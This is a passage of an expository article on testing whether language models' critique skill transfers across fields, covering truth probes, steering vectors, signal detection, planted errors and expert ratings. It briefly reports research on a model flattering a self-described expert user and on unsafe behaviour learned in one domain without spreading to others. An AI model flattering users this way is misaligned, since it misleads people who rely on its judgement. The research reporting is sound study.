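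Later work found a more general signal alongside the specific ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. But the probes failed almost entirely, with AUCs of about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the domains together did work in this case, so a general signal existed that training on one domain had missed.

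That failure matters for self-critique because users often hope to hear that their work is good. In a large Llama model, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected flattery with an AUC of 0.74 before the model's chat training and 0.62 afterwards. Ying and colleagues also found that changing activity along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while changing it along domain-specific directions increased that preference. So the model may contain a general signal of truth but make little use of it.

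Whether a probe transfers may depend more on the number of steps in the task than on the subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52. It classified simple statements about cities as true or false with an AUC of 0.96, but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on that task.

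Asking the model whether a statement was correct sometimes helped. With the question, probes trained on two-step sums worked on facts about cities, where they had otherwise done poorly. This resembles the benefit of Gick and Holyoak's hint, but asking did not solve the problem with longer tasks. Reviewing a memo takes many steps, so these signals may be least reliable there. However, Poulis and colleagues tested only small models and measured the activations before the models had written out any reasoning.

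### A vector that makes models more critical

Probes only read a model's activations, but researchers can also change them and test whether the model finds more errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a "critique vector".

Their method for building the vector starts from the observation that models sometimes give the correct final answer after a mistake in their reasoning, without mentioning the mistake. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and then 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers inserted "3 + 4 = 6" into the model's reasoning, which then concluded that she earns $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18. Three of the four models they tested did this on 55% to 78% of such school problems.

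1. Take 1,000 school mathematics questions and run the model normally, so that both its reasoning and its final answer are right.
2. Run it again with an inserted error, so that its reasoning is wrong but its final answer is right.
3. Average the activations over each final answer, and subtract the normal run from the run with the error.
4. Average these differences over all the questions. The result is the critique vector, v.

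To use it on a new task, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at one layer of the model:

new h = h + α × v

A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α less. On ProcessBench, setting α to 1 raised the share of mathematical errors the models found by about five percentage points. On BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of puzzles that includes arithmetic and logical deduction, it raised the share one model found from 52% to 56%. When the researchers inserted errors into that model's own reasoning on school problems, its final accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with a positive α and fell to just over 50% with a negative one.

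These results show that the vector affects how models handle errors, but they do not clearly show that it improves their judgement. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "but", "Nope" and "wrongly", which suggests a tendency to object. The model that found more errors on the puzzles also became worse at accepting sound solutions. Phan and colleagues consider this loss unimportant because the combined F1 score still rose, but F1 can rise without better judgement. For example, a critic that finds 50% of errors and accepts 90% of sound solutions has an F1 score of 64. If it starts to object more readily, and so finds 55% and accepts 88%, its score rises to 68, though it distinguishes sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as before.

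The benefit also faded on ordinary problems without inserted errors. Phan and colleagues describe consistent gains there, but accuracy rose in seven of their 16 comparisons, stayed the same in seven and fell in two. Some gains were tiny, such as a rise from 63.3% to 66.7% on one contest, which is one more problem solved out of 30.

All these tests have definite answers. School arithmetic and logic puzzles are different tasks, but neither requires the model to decide whether a meeting is good evidence that someone knew about a deadline. A useful next experiment would add the same vector while a model reviews legal memos, some with errors and some without. The experiment would take few resources, and it could show whether the vector helps the model find legal errors or only makes it criticize more.

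### Correlated benchmark scores

Models that do well in mathematics usually do well in law too, but this doesn't show that training in one improves the other. A simpler explanation is that larger models with more and better training data tend to improve at everything. Similarly, chess players' higher intelligence scores don't show that playing chess raises intelligence.

Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 35, 55 and 75 in law, a perfect correlation. A developer then trains the middle model on mathematics until it scores 80, hoping its law score will rise to 75. If the model improved only through practice with equations, its law score could stay at 55. The developer cannot predict which will happen from the original scores, because the models differed in much more than their mathematics training.

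In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training with a verifier improved their model's mathematics, but its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, stayed at 43.4%. A gain on one test therefore need not bring a gain on another, though this one result doesn't prove that mathematics never helps with science.

Correlations among models that have all had similar fine-tuning are more informative. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for any two domains, the frequency of a trained behaviour in one predicted its frequency in the other, and that this relationship was much the same across model families and sizes. It held when training could change the whole model, but when training changed only the final three layers, a model could learn an unsafe behaviour in the training domain without it spreading to the other. A relationship that holds across many models can therefore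 fail for the next one if developers train it differently.

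## How to test whether critique skill has transferred

A direct test needs one base model, two kinds of fine-tuning, and a large set of documents with known flaws. Running the models is easier than deciding which of their criticisms are right and distinguishing better judgement from a greater tendency to criticize.

### The models and the documents

1. Keep one copy of the base model unchanged, as the original.
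2. Fine-tune a second copy, the critic, to find and explain errors in proofs and programs, some flawed and some sound.
3. Fine-tune a third copy, the control, for as long on the same proofs and programs, but have it summarise passages instead of looking for errors. This active control learns the same habits of quoting a line and commenting on it.
4. Choose the test fields and write down how far each is from the training, before anyone sees a score. A reasonable order is new mathematics, physics, law, policy and fiction.
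5. Give all three copies the same documents and instructions. For each document, ask for a verdict, a rating from 0 to 100 of how likely it is to contain a serious error, and a written critique.
6. Score documents that the model wrote separately from documents by other authors.

A test that uses fiction needs a narrow definition of a flaw. If a character burns a letter in chapter two and reads it aloud in chapter nine, most readers will agree that something is wrong, but they may not agree on whether an ending is dull.

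Comparing the critic with the control within each field is more informative than comparing results across fields, because the model may know more about one field than another. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. The researchers attribute this gap partly to the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature.

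Instructions also affect the results a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% of the errors in the machine-learning papers when given a one-sentence prompt and 72% when given 978 lines of instructions. Testers should therefore also run the original model with the best instructions available. If it then does as well as the critic, a developer could skip the training.

To test self-critique, the original model should write a set of memos before any fine-tuning, so that all three copies review the same text. Each copy should see every memo twice, presented once as a stranger's work and once as its own earlier answer, as *Self-Correction Bench* did with planted errors. Each copy should also review memos it has just written, since users will ask for that. Scores on these new memos are harder to compare, because a copy that no longer makes obvious mistakes has only difficult ones left to find.

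### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that every memo gives the critic some impression of how flawed it is, and the critic flags the memo if that impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound memos, measured in units of their spread. The response criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Researchers can calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

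d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(70%) is 0.52. A d' of 0 means the critic is guessing. A positive c means the critic is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means it flags readily.

In this invented example, a critic reviews 100 flawed and 100 sound legal memos before and after training in mathematics.

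| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed memos flagged | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Sound memos flagged | 20 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| d' | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| c | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| Correct verdicts | 130 of 200 | 132 of 200 |

The critic now catches 20 more errors, but it is no better at telling flawed memos from sound ones. It has only lowered its threshold, and an instruction to be stricter might have had the same effect. If it had caught 70 errors with only 20 false alarms, its d' would have risen to 1.37, a real improvement.

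Half of these memos are flawed, which is unlikely in an office. Suppose that only one memo in ten is flawed and the critic reviews 1,000.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed memos flagged (of 100) | 50 | 70 |
| Sound memos flagged (of 900) | 180 | 342 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 17% |

A lawyer who reads every flag now sees 20 more real errors and 162 more false alarms, or about eight false alarms for each extra real error. That may be worthwhile if a missed error could lose a case, but it isn't evidence of transfer.

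The formulas assume that the impressions of flawed and sound memos have the same spread, which may be wrong. Using the ratings from 0 to 100 avoids this assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each level of a confidence rating acts as a separate threshold, and that the AUC, calculated across all of them, measures sensitivity without assuming any particular distribution. In the example, the AUC would be about 0.72 both before and after training.

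### Cases where only the criterion moved

The pattern in the example is common in practice. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. When the recommendation came with a long account of checks that another model had supposedly made, the judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The drop came from false alarms, which rose from 39% to 60% as c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while the judges caught at least 99% of the errors throughout. The d' values, 2.42 and 2.68, are rough because z is very sensitive to small changes near 100%, but the rise in false alarms is clear.

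Researchers can use training to shift a model's criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether a tool would help in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They altered the models' activations to make "yes" more likely, then trained unaltered copies to imitate the altered models. The copies said yes more readily, with no significant change in sensitivity, and this shift carried over to six other benchmarks. A readiness to act can therefore transfer without an improvement in skill. In a test of critique, a researcher who counted only the errors caught could mistake such a shift for far transfer of skill.

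The same mistake has affected research on people. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn common tricks for spreading misinformation by using them. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis of earlier studies of the game. The re-analysis found that, with two exceptions, players became more suspicious of all headlines but no better at telling true from false.

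One of the exceptions, a study in India, found a sizeable improvement (d = 0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the later set may just have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants, neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly. Differences in difficulty are easier to avoid when testing models, because every copy can read the same memos without remembering them from an earlier session.

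The share of false items in a test may also influence people, who can notice when most headlines are fake. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game made players trust true items more when half the items were true, but not when most were false. A model that reads each memo in a separate conversation cannot notice the share, so researchers can use equal numbers of true and false items and calculate the results for a more realistic share afterwards.

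### Planting errors

Open-ended work has no answer key, but an editor can create part of one by adding a fault to a sound memo. Suppose the writer of a memo concludes that the sales manager knew about the March deadline because the manager had received an agenda listing it. If the editor deletes the words about the agenda, the conclusion loses its support, and the testers know where the fault is. OpenAI's contractors did something similar to the code used to train CriticGPT.

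The study by Zubeldia and colleagues is a good example to follow. The AI reviewers read one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies, each with at most four errors. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as an equation whose units make no sense. The best reviewer found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

However, the study's false-positive rate can't be used to calculate d', which requires the share of clean papers that a reviewer flags. The study instead reports the share of a reviewer's flags on clean papers that are wrong. This rate can rise even when the reviewer makes fewer false flags. On the machine-learning papers, detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

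Planted errors are often too easy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) discarded a first set because the models found nearly all of them. The final set of 100 errors, in ten psychology papers, included deletions as well as false statements. The best system caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Omissions matter for this test because many weak memos fail by leaving out a fact the conclusion needs. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers, so part of its success may come from commenting on almost everything.

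An editor can also leave clues, such as a difference in style, that let a critic find the altered sentence without understanding the argument. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 errors that undermine papers' main claims, is designed to avoid such clues. A simple precaution is to make a harmless edit in each sound version, so that signs of editing don't reveal which version is flawed.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a critic cannot look up a planted error online. The critic might still find the original document and compare it with the altered version, so the test should use unpublished documents or block web access.

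The most serious problem is that planted errors may differ from natural ones in ways that nobody notices. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into worked multiplications and trained small models to recognise and correct these mistakes. They copied the kinds of mistake that models make, and their program could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of one model's natural errors. Yet after training, that model recognised 83% of the planted errors and only 20% of the natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, another model recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones.

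Wu and colleagues think that natural errors depend on their context. A random wrong digit may stand out to a model, while a wrong digit the model produced itself seems right at that point in the calculation. The models were very small, but the gap is large enough that a test of critique should include natural errors too. A critic that improves only on planted errors may have learned to recognize how editors insert errors into memos.

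### The BMJ trials

Researchers have also used planted errors to test training for human critics. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned 609 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to a one-day workshop, a self-taught course or no training. The reviewers assessed three reports of clinical trials, one before the training and two after. Each report contained nine major and five minor planted errors.

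| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting it | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

The training covered how to assess clinical trials, so this is near transfer. The gain was less than one and a quarter errors. Six months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in how many errors they found, after the researchers adjusted for the first review and for multiple tests. But 91% of the self-taught group still recommended rejecting the third paper, compared with 74% of the untrained group.

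All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial could not measure how often reviewers rejected sound papers. The trained reviewers may have become better at judging trials, or they may only have become harsher, and the lasting difference in rejections fits the second explanation at least as well. Including one sound paper would have helped to distinguish between the two. The test documents should also be hard to trace, because some reviewers in this trial found the original articles, realised that somebody had corrupted the papers, and looked harder for errors.

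*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a further analysis of which errors the reviewers caught. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Biased randomisation was the easiest to detect, and over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it. Editors could not rely on reviewers to notice errors about the context of a study. A test of critique should report results for each kind of error, because a gain on one kind and a loss on another could cancel out in an average.

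Later research on training peer reviewers is not much more encouraging. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten trials and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Only one of its comparisons measured how many errors reviewers found. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average, and untrained reviewers found 2.7.

### Asking experts

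Tests that use natural errors need expert judges. In the largest example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and then judged whether those with at least some significance had sufficient evidence. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported.

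| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Sufficient evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more significant. GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human reviewers overall, although the scientists who rated the criticisms had also chosen which human was best. The prompt required the models to quote evidence for every point, so the evidence column partly reflects that instruction.

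These scores do not include a hit rate, because nobody had a complete list of each paper's flaws. Human reviews are a poor substitute for that list. About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had written, so a test that used the reviews as its answer key would have counted them all as false alarms. But the scientists judged 82% of these unmatched criticisms to be correct.

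A critic can also find the right place without identifying the problem there. For 83% of the human criticisms, the three models together commented on the same part of the paper, but they made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. In a transfer test, judges should therefore score the verdict, the location and the explanation separately.

Some of the models' mistakes came from not knowing a field's standards, which is also a risk for a critic trained on proofs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps this information internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. The scientists left 54 comments about this weakness, more than about any other.

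Two expert scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether the criticism was correct in 86% of cases. But because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28. They agreed on significance 60% of the time. Expert ratings are therefore least dependable for identifying wrong criticisms, which is necessary for measuring a false-alarm rate. At least two experts should judge each criticism, without knowing which copy of the model wrote it, and discuss their disagreements.

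### Waiting for later events

Sometimes the truth comes out later, for instance when a court establishes the date the supplier learned of the deadline. Such evidence doesn't depend on what the experts already believed, and a model cannot have seen it in training if the events are recent enough.

A true conclusion can still rest on a bad argument, so later events are most useful for checking specific criticisms. If the critic warned that the new ring road, not free buses, might explain the fall in traffic, comparing several towns could show whether the critic was right.

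### How many documents the test needs

The BMJ researchers calculated that they needed 190 reviewers in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. For a model, the number of documents matters as well. If the critic and the control both start near the values in the worked example, a rough formula for the number of flawed memos is:

n = 55 / (gain in d')²

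The test needs the same number of sound memos. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level.

| Gain in d' | Errors caught per 100, with false alarms held at 20% | Flawed memos needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 instead of 50 | 220 |
| 0.3 | 62 instead of 50 | 610 |
| 0.2 | 58 instead of 50 | 1,375 |
| 0.1 | 54 instead of 50 | 5,500 |

The true numbers should be somewhat lower, because the formula treats the critic's and the control's results as independent even though both read the same memos. With only 100 memos of each kind, as in the worked example, the margin of error on the difference in d' is about ±0.5, so the test could miss even a large gain.

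A test of transfer needs more than one trained critic, however many memos it uses. Fine-tuning involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two critics trained in the same way may end up with different skills. Training five critics and five controls would give some idea of how much they vary.

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study needed roughly seven to ten minutes per criticism, so having experts review thousands of memos in every field would be very expensive. A practical compromise is to use planted errors for the large sample and a few hundred natural errors to check that any large gain is real.

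### What would count as transfer

The researchers should set their rules in advance. In the rules below, the smallest gain over the control that matters is 0.2 in d'.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| No gain on the kind of proofs and programs used in training | The critic didn't learn, so the test cannot measure transfer |
| A gain on those, but reliably less than 0.2 in every new field | No meaningful transfer |
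| A gain in new mathematics, but reliably less than 0.2 in law, policy and fiction | Near transfer only |
| A gain of at least 0.2 in law, policy or fiction, clearly above zero, for both planted and natural errors | Far transfer to that field |
| More hits and more false alarms, with d' unchanged | A greater readiness to object, but no transfer of skill |
| A margin of error that includes both 0 and 0.2 | Undecided |

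Physics lies between near and far transfer, so researchers should report a gain there separately. They should keep the gains in units of d', because dividing them by the gain in mathematics would bring back the problems of the Transferability Index. Testing three distant fields makes a chance success more likely than testing one, so they should name one of the three, perhaps law, as the main test.

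The same rules apply to memos the model wrote itself. A model might get better at critiquing other people's memos and still accept unsupported inferences in its own. That improvement would be far transfer, and it would help a law firm check its staff's work, but it would not justify relying on the model's self-critique.
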